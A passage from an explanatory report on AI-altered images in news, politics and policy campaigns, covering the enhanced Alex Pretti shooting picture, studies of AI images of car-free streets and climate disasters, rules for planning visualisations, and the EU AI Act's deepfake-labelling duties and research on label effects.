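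Bystanders filmed the shooting from several angles. One frame, 1 minute and 3 seconds into a bystander's video, shows Pretti going down among the agents, but it is dark and very blurry when enlarged. Someone enhanced it with generative AI, which fills in blur with invented detail. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) found that the result carried SynthID, an invisible watermark for images that Google's AI tools create or edit. Snopes displayed two clearer versions beside the blurry original, so more than one such picture was in circulation.

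The picture was on social media by 25 January. One Facebook user captioned it "It's on video and here is a freeze frame", according to Roley, in *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations*. The fact-checkers who compared it with the video included Roley, Briceño, Thompson, in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, and Full Fact, in *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026). The following list combines their comparisons.

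| In the enhanced picture | In the bystanders' footage |
|---|---|
| A kneeling agent with no head and no hands | A blurred but complete person |
| A sharp hand with a wedding band where his head should be | Another agent's hand, too blurred to show a ring |
| An officer's leg merged with a gun on the ground | Too blurred to make out |
| A lump of ice or rock in the corner | The sole of a man's boot |
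| Grainy asphalt | A paved road with dirt and snow |
| An indistinct object in Pretti's right hand | A phone, clear from other angles |

Full Fact points out that the general shapes match the video, so the picture had some basis in reality, which made it harder to argue about. The forensics expert Hany Farid told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo*, 2026) that it was more nuanced than many AI images because it combined something real with hallucinated elements. The newspaper adds that anyone who called it fake could seem to be siding with the agents.

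### A gun or a phone

The software left few things unclear, but one was the object in Pretti's hand, which some people thought was a gun. Raymond Thomas, a retired US general, posted the picture on X in response to a post by Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, who had called Pretti "a would-be assassin". Others shared the same picture to condemn the agents.

Nearly everything in the original frame is blurred, so a viewer can see that it doesn't establish what Pretti was holding. The enhanced picture shows a dark shape among sharp hands and clothing, and a viewer may reasonably think that such a sharp picture shows enough of the object to identify it. Miller's supporters saw a gun and the agents' critics saw a phone, probably because each group saw what it expected, although the enhancement had added no information about the object.

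Several other videos show Pretti holding a phone before agents tackled him. Frame-by-frame review showed an agent in a grey coat taking away Pretti's gun, which authenticated footage shows coming from his belt holster. The agent took the gun before the moment in the enhanced picture and is outside its frame, so even a perfectly sharp photograph of that moment could not have shown that Pretti had already lost his gun.

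The picture could mislead in the other direction too. It shows an agent's gun aimed at Pretti's head or back (news reports differ), but Full Fact notes that the original frame is blurry there. *Bennie Thompson appears to display AI-gen image of Alex Pretti shooting*, in the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, objects that the picture makes the shooting look like an execution. The objection has some force, because the gun's position affects how people judge the agent, and the enhanced picture makes that position look more certain than the original does.

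### Television and Congress

The cable channel MS NOW aired a different enhanced picture, a portrait of Pretti based on his official staff photograph from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where he worked. The original was a poor-quality photo of a photo, and somebody had used AI to make it clearer. The new version gave Pretti broader shoulders, a deeper tan and a less pronounced nose, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). It also garbled the embroidered text on his shirt.

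Critics such as the podcaster Joe Rogan accused the channel of making Pretti more handsome. MS NOW said it had taken the picture from the internet without knowing it was edited. The Daily Mail and International Business Times also ran it. PetaPixel notes that AI models tend to make people better-looking, so the change may have been unintentional. The portrait showed nothing about the shooting, but it could still affect sympathy for Pretti. According to The Minnesota Star Tribune, the picture of the shooting itself never appeared in credible news outlets.

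Durbin displayed the image during a Senate speech on Wednesday 28 January and said that it showed the last second before the killing. "In his right hand is his camera," he said, and "no gun, obvious", according to the transcript in Grabien's *Dem Sen. Durbin Used a Fake, AI Generated Image*. He added, "The photo tells the story."

Durbin was right that Pretti had no gun in his hand, but he could not have learned it from this picture, in which other people had seen a gun. In the same speech he accused the administration of telling Americans "don't believe your eyes", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Responds To The Killing Of Alex Pretti On The Senate Floor*. The genuine videos supported that accusation, but he held up an altered picture instead, which gave his opponents an easy way to change the subject.

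On Friday Durbin's office acknowledged the mistake. A spokesperson said that the picture "had been widely circulated online" and that staff only realised afterwards that it "had been slightly edited", according to The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026). The picture's layout matches the video, but its details were changed more than "slightly". As of May, the page for the speech on Durbin's website, *Sen. Durbin on Alex Pretti Shooting and DHS Funding*, carried no correction.

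On 10 February, after the admission, Bennie Thompson, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, appeared to show the same picture at a hearing with three homeland security officials, according to WCBM's *Democrat appears to use AI-generated photo of Alex Pretti's death during hearing*. The version he showed still included the headless agent.

Two days later the same officials faced a Senate committee. Michigan Public's *Top immigration officials are questioned about enforcement as a shutdown at DHS* (2026) reports that its Republican chairman, Rand Paul, had them watch, frame by frame, video of the events before Pretti's death and asked whether the shoving, pepper spray and final shots were justified. Bernie Moreno, another Republican, objected that a video on social media should not be enough to indict people. Replaying video slowly, as Paul did, can make an act look more deliberate.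 But the video showed real events, so the officials could dispute what it meant without first disputing whether it was real.

### What a record of source and alteration would have changed

A notice saying "this is a drawing" would have changed nothing in 2003, because Powell himself said the pictures were drawings. PBS (2003) called them "illustrations" in its report on the speech. A notice saying "AI altered this" would have been much more useful in 2026, because the enhanced picture looked like a photograph and nothing visible in the file identified it as anything else. Durbin called it a "photo", and Kay Burley, a former British news presenter, called it a "deeply troubling image" on X. When someone told her that AI had made it, she replied that there was a difference between "photo" and "image".

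The picture carried a record of its alteration, a SynthID mark, which Briceño found by uploading it to Google's Gemini. Briceño published the result on 27 January, the day before the speech, and Durbin's staff could have done the same check. Users on X added a note saying that AI had enhanced the picture, but it still got more than nine million views, according to NBC News Clone's *AI-altered photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality*, an adapted copy of an NBC News report. A note on X is also missing from the copy when somebody downloads the picture and prints it for a speech.

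A visible mark might not have stopped Durbin's staff. They overlooked a man without a head, and ZDF's editors broadcast a clip with a Sora watermark on it. A link to the source would probably have helped more. Anyone who compared the enhanced picture with the frame at 1:03 would have seen how little the camera had recorded, and could have chosen one of the clearer videos.

The most informative notice in this period was on a photo the White House had posted of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong, edited to make her appear to cry during her arrest. The disclaimer on X reads "digitally altered to make Nekima Levy Armstrong appear to be in distress". The wording identifies the invented detail, which "AI-enhanced" does not. For the Pretti picture, an equivalent would be "The original does not show what is in his hand". To write such a notice, somebody has to compare the two versions, which software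 can't do if the original is missing.

Powell's drawings needed a record of the evidence behind each part, similar to the cue sheet that documentary producers keep for generated footage. It would have listed the informant behind each fermenter, pump and rail car, and most of the entries would probably have named Curveball. Powell's staff and CIA officers had worked on the speech since 29 January, according to the National Security Archive, so someone had time to ask why so much depended on one man.

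The sheet alone would not have exposed the lie. "Reported by an eyewitness and supported by three other sources" sounds reassuring, and it is roughly what Powell told the Council. The record would also have had to include the reasons for doubt, such as the warnings about Curveball, but these had not reached Powell or had not persuaded the people around him.

Governments also have to protect their informants, which limits what they can publish about a drawing's origin. But Powell had already told the Council the informant's profession, his role in the factory, the date of the accident and that he was hiding abroad. Adding that the CIA had never interviewed him would have helped the Council judge how reliable the drawings were, while revealing little more about who he was.

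## AI images of car-free streets and flooded cities in policy campaigns

Nobody can check a picture of how a street might look in 2040 the way inspectors could search Iraq for the trucks in Powell's drawings. Such a picture is neither true nor false when people see it, but it can be badly founded. Researchers at MIT trained an image generator on satellite pictures of Houston from before and after Hurricane Harvey in 2017, then had it draw new floods. Chu (2024) reports in *New AI tool generates realistic satellite images of future flooding* that some of its pictures showed water on high ground, where flooding was physically impossible. When the team combined the generator with a physical flood model, the flooded area in the pictures matched the model's forecast pixel by pixel.

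How a street would look under a new transport law is harder to check, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Campaigners still adopted image generators early. In *How DALL-E 2 Can Be a Valuable Tool in the Fight*, Littlefield (2022), an advocate for safer streets, describes compiling a booklet of the prompts that worked best for redesigning roads. Another campaigner, Zach Katz, posted AI images of redesigned streets on Twitter and later supplied prompts for an experiment on whether such images change minds.

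### Streets without cars

That experiment was the first of two surveys in *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies* (Dubey, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 3,129 Americans in total. Participants read about a hypothetical bill to expand public transport, improve pavements and build bus and bike lanes on major roads. The bill would cost $500 billion, according to MIT Sloan's *AI-generated visuals of re-imagined sustainable cities* (2024). The researchers worded it to be ambitious and antagonistic because real proposals like it often divide people.

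Participants then saw pictures from Google Maps of busy American roads, such as the I-35 highway in Austin. After each picture, one group read a short description of the change, another saw a simple cartoon, and a third saw a photorealistic AI image of the same road. The researchers made the AI images with inpainting, in which a user marks part of an existing picture and the generator fills it in from a prompt, so the result can combine real buildings with an invented bike lane. The researchers did not tell participants that AI had made the images.

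In the first survey, in December 2022, participants rated their support for the bill from 1 to 10 and said whether they would sign a petition for it.

| "After" version | Support, everyone | Support, Republicans | Republicans willing to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5.4 | 3.7 | 17.6% |
| Cartoon | 6.0 | 3.5 | 16.7% |
| AI image | 6.4 | 4.8 | 32.5% |

The AI image raised average support by one point compared with the text, or about a third of a standard deviation. The cartoon raised it by 0.6 points, so realism can account for at most the remaining 0.4. Some or all of that 0.4 may come from other differences between the cartoons and the AI images, such as colour. In their commentary *Visualizing greener cities*, Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) ask whether the composition, the people shown or the story in the picture might have raised support.

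Republicans responded differently. The cartoon had no effect on them, but the AI image nearly doubled the share who said they would sign: 27 of the 83 who saw it, compared with 18 of the 102 who read the text. These groups are small, and Republicans' average support was still on the opposing side of the scale. Democrats and Independents showed a similar pattern with smaller differences.

The second survey, preregistered and run in August 2023, used new images from a different generator, Stable Diffusion, and reproduced the overall result. The Republican pattern was similar, but not all the differences were significant. The effect on support is therefore better established than the idea that AI images are especially persuasive to Republicans.

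The researchers think the images worked by helping people imagine the bill's outcome. In the second survey, people who saw AI images rated them 8.4 out of 10 on this, against 7.0 for the text and 6.6 for the cartoons. They also agreed more strongly that the bill would improve their lives (6.0, against 5.2 and 5.4). But the first question measured how easily people could picture an outcome, not whether the bill would produce it, so an equally attractive picture of something the bill could never deliver might have scored just as well.

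Both surveys took about two minutes, and neither used a representative sample or a real bill. In *Sustainable policies get a boost from AI-generated visuals*, Dubey told Walsh that the images moved people only a little, but "sometimes that small bump is all you need", for instance when a petition is close to its target. The team planned to test the images on real petitions or votes next.

### What a finished street leaves out

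The researchers disclosed the cost, which was part of the bill. But a picture of a finished street can't show the taxes that paid for it, the years of roadworks, or where the traffic went, which matters a great deal if the road used to be an interstate highway. It also shows only one kind of weather, and a bike lane is less appealing in sleet than in June.

A more basic problem is that nobody had designed these streets. The bill described three kinds of investment, and the generator added details such as the width of the pavement and where people would sit or walk. The driver's gaze in the collision video is also invented, but the real driver was looking somewhere, so the video could misrepresent what happened.

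Pairing the pictures adds a further bias, because the "before" picture was an ordinary view of a road full of traffic, while the "after" picture was designed to show the road at its best. A fairer comparison would show both in the same light and at the same time of day.

These images can reasonably be defended on the grounds that every campaign presents its best case, and a sentence about safer, greener streets leaves out the roadworks too. Opponents of the bill can use the same cheap software to show a traffic jam on the next road over. The surveys showed people only one side's pictures, so the effect could well be smaller in a contested vote, where the two sides' pictures would compete much as the two sides do in court.

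### Flooded and burning cities

Other campaigns show futures to avoid. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such images on 2,580 Americans. All participants read a call for climate action, and some also saw an AI image. Everyone then rated their willingness to make personal sacrifices for the climate on a seven-point scale.

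The first experiment compared the call alone with the same call alongside a schematic or near-photographic picture of a flooded city. The realistic pictures, made with Midjourney, resembled places such as New York and Miami. The schematic ones were simplified versions of the same floods, drawn with ChatGPT. The second experiment repeated the comparison with fictional cities facing wildfire, a hurricane or coastal flooding.

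Both kinds of picture made people feel more fear, sadness, guilt and despair, but the realistic ones had a stronger effect (1.05 points in the first experiment, compared with 0.69 for the schematic ones). The realistic pictures also made people feel that somebody was trying to restrict their freedom (up 0.83 points), which the schematic ones did not (0.07). This feeling was associated with reactance, the anger and counter-arguing that people direct at a message they find manipulative.

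The coefficients show how the two responses could cancel out. Each point of fear and sadness went with 0.43 points more willingness to make sacrifices, a gain of about 0.45 points for the realistic picture. Each point of perceived threat to freedom went with 0.54 points more reactance, and each point of reactance with 0.70 points less willingness, a loss of about 0.31 points for the same picture. The schematic picture gained about 0.30 points through fear and sadness and lost only 0.03 through reactance.

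| Average willingness, first experiment | |
|---|---|
| Text only | 4.2 |
| Schematic picture | 4.6 |
| Realistic picture | 4.5 |

The gain from the realistic picture was not statistically significant, and the gain from the schematic one was borderline. In the second experiment, the schematic pictures also made people feel pressured, and neither kind significantly affected willingness. Bünzli and Eppler tentatively suggest that campaigners who want AI disaster images should use schematic ones. This seems sensible, but it rests mainly on the first experiment.

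The calculation also assumes that reactance causes unwillingness. The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but only measured reactance, and the call to action may have annoyed some people because they already did not want to pay more for petrol.

### Suspicion and labels in the third experiment

The third experiment, with 1,494 people, used only the realistic pictures. One group read the text alone, one read it with an unlabelled picture, and one read it with a picture and a notice that the picture was "created by artificial intelligence". The researchers asked people who saw a picture whether they thought it was a photograph or an AI image, or were unsure. They reported the results for the unlabelled group in two parts.

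| What participants saw | Willingness | Change in feeling of threat to freedom | Change in trust in the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4.8 | | |
| Unlabelled picture, taken for a photograph | 4.9 | +0.33 | Not significant |
| Unlabelled picture, suspected to be AI or unsure | 4.3 | +0.68 | -0.62 |
| Labelled picture | 4.6 | +0.60 | -0.60 |

The paper's main result is the half-point drop among suspicious viewers. Bünzli and Eppler compare it with the annoyance people feel when they discover undisclosed advertising, and see it as a reason to be open about AI. But they did not assign anyone to be suspicious. People who distrust climate campaigns may be both quicker to suspect a fake and less willing to make sacrifices, whatever picture they see. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and politics, which would remove only part of this difference.

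The coefficients support the same conclusion. Multiplied out as before, they imply that the suspicious group's fear, reactance and loss of trust would together lower willingness by only about 0.06 points, far less than the half point observed. Something else probably explains most of the gap, and attitudes people already held are an obvious candidate.

A safer comparison treats everyone who saw the unlabelled picture as one group, since people were assigned to it at random. In that group, 148 people took the picture for a photograph. If the three groups were about equal in size, about 350 did not, and the whole group's average willingness was about 4.5. That is lower than the 4.8 for text alone, so the picture does seem to have backfired somewhat. The labelled group's average of 4.6 was not significantly different from the text group's, but it was also close to 4.5, so the label made little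 difference.

Labelling the flood picture as AI-generated lowered trust in whoever sent it but did not make the picture less upsetting. The labelled picture raised fear, sadness, guilt and despair by 1.11 points over the text alone, compared with 1.07 among people who took it for a photograph. Being upset by a picture known to be AI-generated isn't necessarily a mistake, because the flood was hypothetical for everybody and a person can reasonably be sad about a possible flood.

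### Why one kind of picture worked and the other did not

Bünzli and Eppler's explanation is that images persuade people when they show attractive futures but not when they show disasters. This is plausible because few people feel pressured by a picture of a pleasant street. But the two sets of experiments also differed in most other respects, so there are other possible explanations, some easier to rule out than others.

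Suspicion of AI can't be the whole explanation. Dubey and colleagues never asked participants whether they thought the images were artificial, so it is unclear how many did. Their first survey took place only months after OpenAI opened its image generator to large numbers of people, when participants probably had less reason to be suspicious than people do now. But in the disaster experiment, even people who took the picture for a photograph were no more willing to make sacrifices than people who saw no picture (4.9 against 4.8), though their trust should, if anything, have made them easier to persuade.

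The two teams also asked participants for different things. Supporting a bill in a survey requires no sacrifice, and a picture of the bill's benefits is directly relevant to that choice. Bünzli and Eppler asked people to accept personal sacrifices, and a flooded city does not show what those sacrifices would achieve. Neither team separated the effect of the request from the effect of the picture's mood. An experiment could do this by showing the same street either flooded or car-free and asking everyone about the same bill.

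Novelty may also affect how much an image sways people. Participants in all the disaster experiments already rated the risks of climate change as high, so they learned little from the pictures, whereas few people have seen I-35 without cars. Familiarity may also explain why an animation swayed mock jurors in a plane crash case but not in a car crash case.

Place could also matter, since the street images showed real roads and the disaster images showed invented cities. *ClimateGAN* (2021), a paper on an earlier flood generator, reports preliminary results from an experiment on this. People who saw their own home under water were more likely to see climate change as a real threat to them than people who saw a generic flooded house or no picture. Bünzli and Eppler think a familiar place might instead make viewers feel more manipulated if a campaign chose it for them.

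Evidence from other climate communication is mixed. A University of Geneva analysis of 71 studies with 216,000 participants found that images and emotional stories motivate people more than facts do, according to Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study*. But in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment with 1,654 people, AI-written letters in the voice of a future person or the reader's future child did no better than a factual climate report and raised neither support for climate policies nor donations. The letters had no pictures, so vivid messages other than realistic images can also fail to persuade.

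AI images may also distract people from a campaign's cause. In a University of East Anglia study of 171 AI-generated charity images, audiences moved from discussing humanitarian issues to arguing about technology and trust (*When charities use AI images, the public stops talking about the cause*, 2026). Amnesty's AI images of the Colombian protests had the same result.

### Renderings and the places that were built

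Architects have for much longer faced the problem of how to picture the future honestly. The English landscape designer Humphry Repton (1752–1818) showed clients systematic before-and-after pictures of their estates. He worried about scale and preferred to judge distance by a horse or cow, because trees vary too much in size.

Unlike a campaign picture, an architect's rendering can eventually be compared with the finished place. *What you see is not always what you get* (Downes and Lange, 2015) compares 28 renderings of 12 projects in Sheffield and Dublin with photographs Downes took at each site, from viewpoints as close as possible to those in the renderings.

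Every rendering showed dry weather, most showed sunshine, and most were set in late spring or summer. The renderings most often left out street clutter such as bins, signs and railings. A picture of a university building in Sheffield left out the tram's power lines. In Dublin, a rendering of a children's play area beside a street showed no traffic, and one of a park got the size of a wind turbine wrong and placed the viewer in the water. Some viewpoints were in the middle of a busy road.

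A rendering can mislead without any false statement. The building may be exactly the one the developer intends to build, and nobody has claimed that cars will avoid the play area, but a parent looking at the picture will conclude that the place is quiet. A reasonable test is to ask what an ordinary viewer would infer from the rendering and whether the maker's own plans support that inference. By this test, leaving out the traffic is a serious omission, though leaving out the bins is trivial.

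The omissions may not be deliberate. Downes and Lange note that designers often choose the plants after the pictures are finished, that planting is among the first things cut when money is short, and that a scene with fewer objects is quicker to produce. But they also suspect that tidy pictures sell better. Their sample was small, they did not measure what viewers believed, and Downes took all the photographs in one week of August, so the study could not show how the sites look in winter.

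The choice of lens can mislead too. Downes and Lange cite research showing that wide panoramic views make wind turbines look smaller than they are. They also cite allegations that pictures misrepresented turbines at several Scottish wind farms. A panoramic picture could be accurate in every measurement and still lead villagers to expect smaller turbines than the ones that are built.

### Stating the assumptions

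Planning authorities and courts have responded with rules that are more demanding than a label. The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales' *Use of Photomontages and Visualisation Tools* (2024) covers pictures of proposed buildings that experts submit in planning appeals. Anyone who submits one must include:

- an unaltered photograph of the site;
- a plan showing where the camera stood and which way it pointed;
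- a wireframe or block model of the building laid over the photograph;
- the survey data behind it, and any choices about lighting, weather and time of day.

A photorealistic picture must match the light and weather of the photograph, which would rule out pairing a dull "before" with a sunny "after". The expert must also explain why they chose the view, which addresses the problem with the turbine pictures.

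These rules assume that a design exists. A campaigner for the $500 billion bill would have to admit that there was no survey data because no one had planned the street, and that might be the most useful thing a viewer could learn.

The British rules concentrate on AI. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, which applies in England and Wales, requires people to declare which parts of a picture they made or altered with AI and how, and to take responsibility for its accuracy. It also cautions against "exaggerated illustrations of a proposal". According to Duck's *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (2026), the inspectorate introduced the guidance in September 2024 and updated it in February 2026. Mid Devon District Council's *AI guidance note* similarly requires applicants to list the altered buildings, infrastructure or landscape features.

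One of the inspectorate's sample declarations shows how hard this is to word. A planning agent describes an AI image as "for illustrative purposes only" and, in the same sentence, as "an accurate illustrative representation of the proposed extension". A neighbour who wants to know whether the extension will block the light can't tell if the height in the picture is reliable. A better declaration would specify that the height, but not the brickwork, comes from the plans.

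Flood pictures come closest to good practice, because they start from measurements. *FloodVision*, a tool from the American climate research and communication group Climate Central, combines street-level video, laser scanning and GPS to estimate the elevation of every pixel in a scene. AI then draws in the water at a chosen depth. The group asks users to keep a label that reads "modeled flood visualization" and gives the scenario, such as the height of the storm surge. Unlike "created by artificial intelligence", this label lets viewers see what they have to believe for the picture to be relevant.

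BetaNYC (2024), a civic technology group in New York, built FloodGen to turn pictures of the city's streets into flood scenes, partly to "create evidence for communities seeking resilience funding". Such a picture can show an official what a given depth of water would look like in a Bronx street, but evidence that the water will reach that depth has to come from a flood model.

Nobody seems to have tested whether stating the scenario behind an image affects viewers differently from labelling it as AI-generated, the kind of notice that the European Union's rules on deepfakes call for. Viewers might lose less trust in the sender if the scenario is stated, since that gives them a reason to take the picture seriously. A caption for the car-free street might read: "Assumes full funding and that through traffic moves to other roads. No design exists for this street."

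### Showing several futures

Another remedy is to show more than one picture. If forecasters expect a storm surge of 3 to 6 feet, a broadcaster could show the same junction at both depths, as with the pair of clips for the collision case. Viewers would then see the uncertainty and not only the worst case.

Pairs of pictures can also persuade people. WWF UK used AI to show two futures for British nature, one if destruction continues and one if people act now. Both pictures support the same conclusion, because the campaign chose a bad outcome without its policy and a good one with it. To show how uncertain the policy's results are, a campaign would need several pictures of what might happen if the policy were adopted. For the transport bill, one could show the finished boulevard, another the same road half built after the money ran out, and a third a nearby road carrying the displaced traffic.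 Few campaigners would choose to show the last two, so these pictures are more likely to come from a planning authority or a newspaper.

People can also make the pictures themselves, which Bünzli and Eppler suggest may produce less resistance because nobody is trying to manipulate the viewer. In *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026), groups discussed ideas for the future and then looked at AI images based on them. One group noticed a drone that nobody had proposed. The facilitator explained that the software seemed to add such things by itself, and the group treated the picture as provisional. Other participants questioned whether they wanted the city they had been shown at all. Participants could question the images because they knew what they had asked for. Somebody who received the same picture on a campaign leaflet could not know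 that the drone was not part of the plan.

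## The European Union's duty to label deepfakes

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires people to disclose deepfakes, on the assumption that viewers who know AI made a picture can decide for themselves how far to trust it. It does not ban deepfakes or require them to be accurate. A campaign that prints an AI-generated street scene on a leaflet in the EU may now have to tell readers that AI made it, but would not have to add that the drone in the picture is not part of the plan.

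The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the article. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Who has to mark and who has to label

Providers are companies and other bodies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name, as OpenAI does with Sora. They must make sure that the images, video, audio and text their systems generate carry a mark that software can detect, such as the invisible SynthID watermark in the enhanced picture of Alex Pretti.

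Deployers are people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. A deployer who makes a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it, in a way people can see or hear without special tools. A hidden watermark does not satisfy this duty, which seems right, since Senator Durbin's staff did not find the one in the Pretti picture.

The Act defines a "deep fake" broadly, as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or altered, that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can qualify, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be, such as a camera recording, and truthful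 if what it depicts is correct. The maker's intentions don't matter. Deployers must consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the content, including children and people who know little about AI.

A lighter duty applies to deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The maker still has to disclose them, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission interprets this category strictly. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary duty applies. Whether a documentary qualifies as creative depends on the case.

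Many people who spread deepfakes have no duty under Article 50. The Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on content someone else generated are not deployers, although the Commission encourages them to preserve existing marks. A newsroom that airs a Sora clip it found online would therefore rely on its own rules, such as ZDF's, to decide whether to label it.

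### What applies in December 2026

The labelling duty has applied to deployers since 2 August 2026. The marking duty started on the same day for new AI systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave existing ones more time. According to the law firm Steptoe, providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Both duties now apply in full.

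The labelling duty has a lasting gap because, according to the European Commission, nobody has to go back and label a deepfake made before 2 August 2026. The date of publication counts for written articles, but the Commission refers to the date of generation for deepfakes, so a video made in July 2026 and first shown that December apparently needs no label.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

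### The code of practice

Independent experts wrote a code that turns these duties into practical steps, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

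According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), providers agree to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a tool that detects them. Deployers agree to use an icon or label that people notice under normal conditions. It has to be part of the content unless the interface can display it on top. Building the label into the content should help keep it there when somebody shares the picture. The EU offers an optional icon in three variants.

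Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no single marking technique can yet meet all the AI Act's requirements, so providers have to combine several. She adds that there is no detailed guidance on labelling artistic and satirical works.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). The 103 signatories of the section for providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the 219 signatories of the section for deployers include Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania. Midjourney, whose images researchers used in the climate disaster experiments, is not on the list, but the Act still applies to it if it offers its generator in the EU.

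### A realistic video, a cartoon and an avatar

It makes sense to decide whether a video is a deepfake by how it would look without a label. Suppose an engineering firm in the EU generates the photorealistic collision video, which resembles a real street and a real event and could easily pass for footage, and labels it clearly. On a literal reading, the labelled video isn't a deepfake, because it does not falsely appear authentic. It would then need no label, but removing the label would make it a deepfake again, so nobody could ever comply by labelling a deepfake.

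A more serious difficulty is that the duty to disclose is narrower than the definition of a deepfake. Content can be a deepfake because it falsely appears authentic or because it falsely appears truthful, but the deployer only has to disclose that AI made it. The label corrects a viewer who takes the collision video for a recording, but not one who knows that it is a reconstruction and believes that the driver was looking down. The firm would have complied with Article 50 in both cases.

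Police and prosecutors might not have to label deepfakes. The duty does not apply where a law explicitly authorises using a deepfake to detect, investigate or prosecute crimes. The European Commission gives the example of an AI video simulating events that never happened. The exemption was probably meant for undercover work. A European legislature that authorises such deepfakes should not word the law so broadly that it covers reconstructions shown to judges.

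A cartoon diagram of the same collision would probably fall outside the Act. The Commission's examples of things that are not deepfakes include an AI-generated cartoon of an existing picture of a historical event, and an animation of retreating glaciers shown behind a television presenter. The Commission treats photorealism as important but not decisive, so a very misleading drawing might still count as a deepfake.

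The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to stop people mistaking pictures for recordings. But a cartoon can show the driver looking down as clearly as a realistic video, and an animation can exaggerate how far a glacier moved. Powell's drawings of the mobile weapons factories would not have needed a label either.

The avatar of Christopher Pelkey resembled a real person and spoke words he never said, so it would count as a deepfake. The labelling duty is lighter for a digital replica of a dead actor in a film, because audiences can see that the film is fiction. That lighter duty would not apply to the avatar, because a victim's statement to a court is meant to inform the judge.

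It is less clear whether a European family would have any duty, because making such a video for a relative's case might count as personal use. If the duty applied, the Pelkey video would probably have met it, because the Commission accepts a notice at the start when viewers can be expected to see the beginning, as everyone in that courtroom did. Yet the Arizona judges held that no disclaimer could cure the video's fault, which was presenting a sister's ideas as her brother's words. Article 50 would not have required the family to disclose who wrote the script.

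Other European laws fill some of these gaps. The Commission stresses that a label does not make an unlawful deepfake lawful, and that rules on misleading advertising, personal data and people's rights over their image still apply. However, EU data protection law covers only living people, so protection for the dead depends on national law.

### Belief in labelled and unlabelled posts

Article 50 is based on the assumption that people who see a label will discount the content by about the right amount. Experiments with warnings shown before deepfakes suggest that people discount the content too little. For ordinary posts, the closest test of this assumption is *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, which researchers in Germany presented in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

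Researchers began with five online discussion groups, with 18 people in total from the EU and the United States. Participants doubted that labelling would work smoothly but thought it would help them recognise AI images and avoid deception. The researchers then ran a preregistered survey in which 1,354 people judged whether news posts with pictures were true. The posts paired both true and false claims with both human-made and AI-generated images. Earlier experiments had mostly used posts that were both AI-generated and misleading, so they couldn't show how labels affect other kinds of posts.

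Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they also increased both belief in false claims with human-made images and doubt about true claims with AI images. The researchers attributed these side effects to overreliance, meaning that participants treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. A label only shows how an image was made, and a false claim can come with a genuine photograph.

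People who see labels on some pictures may also assume they can trust the unlabelled ones. Research on fact-checking has found a similar "implied truth effect", in which people trust unlabelled posts more because they suppose somebody has checked them. Under Article 50, that assumption would often be wrong. Unlabelled pictures in Europe include deepfakes made before August 2026, deepfakes made for private purposes, cartoons, and genuine footage with a false description, like the Florida clip on ZDF. The EU's Digital Services Act narrows this gap a little by listing the marking of deceptive pictures, whatever tool made them, among the steps very large platforms may take.

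The hesitancy about true claims matters more for honest illustrators, because it can extend to measured details such as the skid mark. Altay and Gilardi found a similar effect with text. Readers trusted even true headlines less when they were labelled as AI-generated, because they assumed that AI had written the whole story.

The survey measured people's first reactions to short posts. People might learn over time that "AI-generated" doesn't mean "false", particularly if they often see the label on accurate material. But the label would then also become less effective against false claims, because its effect on them seems to come partly from the same misunderstanding.

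### "Made with AI" and "could mislead"

The wording of a label changes its effect. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process labels, which tell people how an image was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. Article 50 requires a process label.

In two preregistered experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and the others saw it with one of several labels. Participants first said how likely they were to share or "like" the post. After an unrelated task to distract them, they rated how much they believed its claim.

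The first experiment, with 3,223 people, used labels from real platforms and policies. In the second, with 4,356 people, the researchers built labels from separate parts, so each could describe the process, warn that the image "could mislead people", or do both.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | First | -0.14 |
| False, according to fact-checkers | First | -0.23 |
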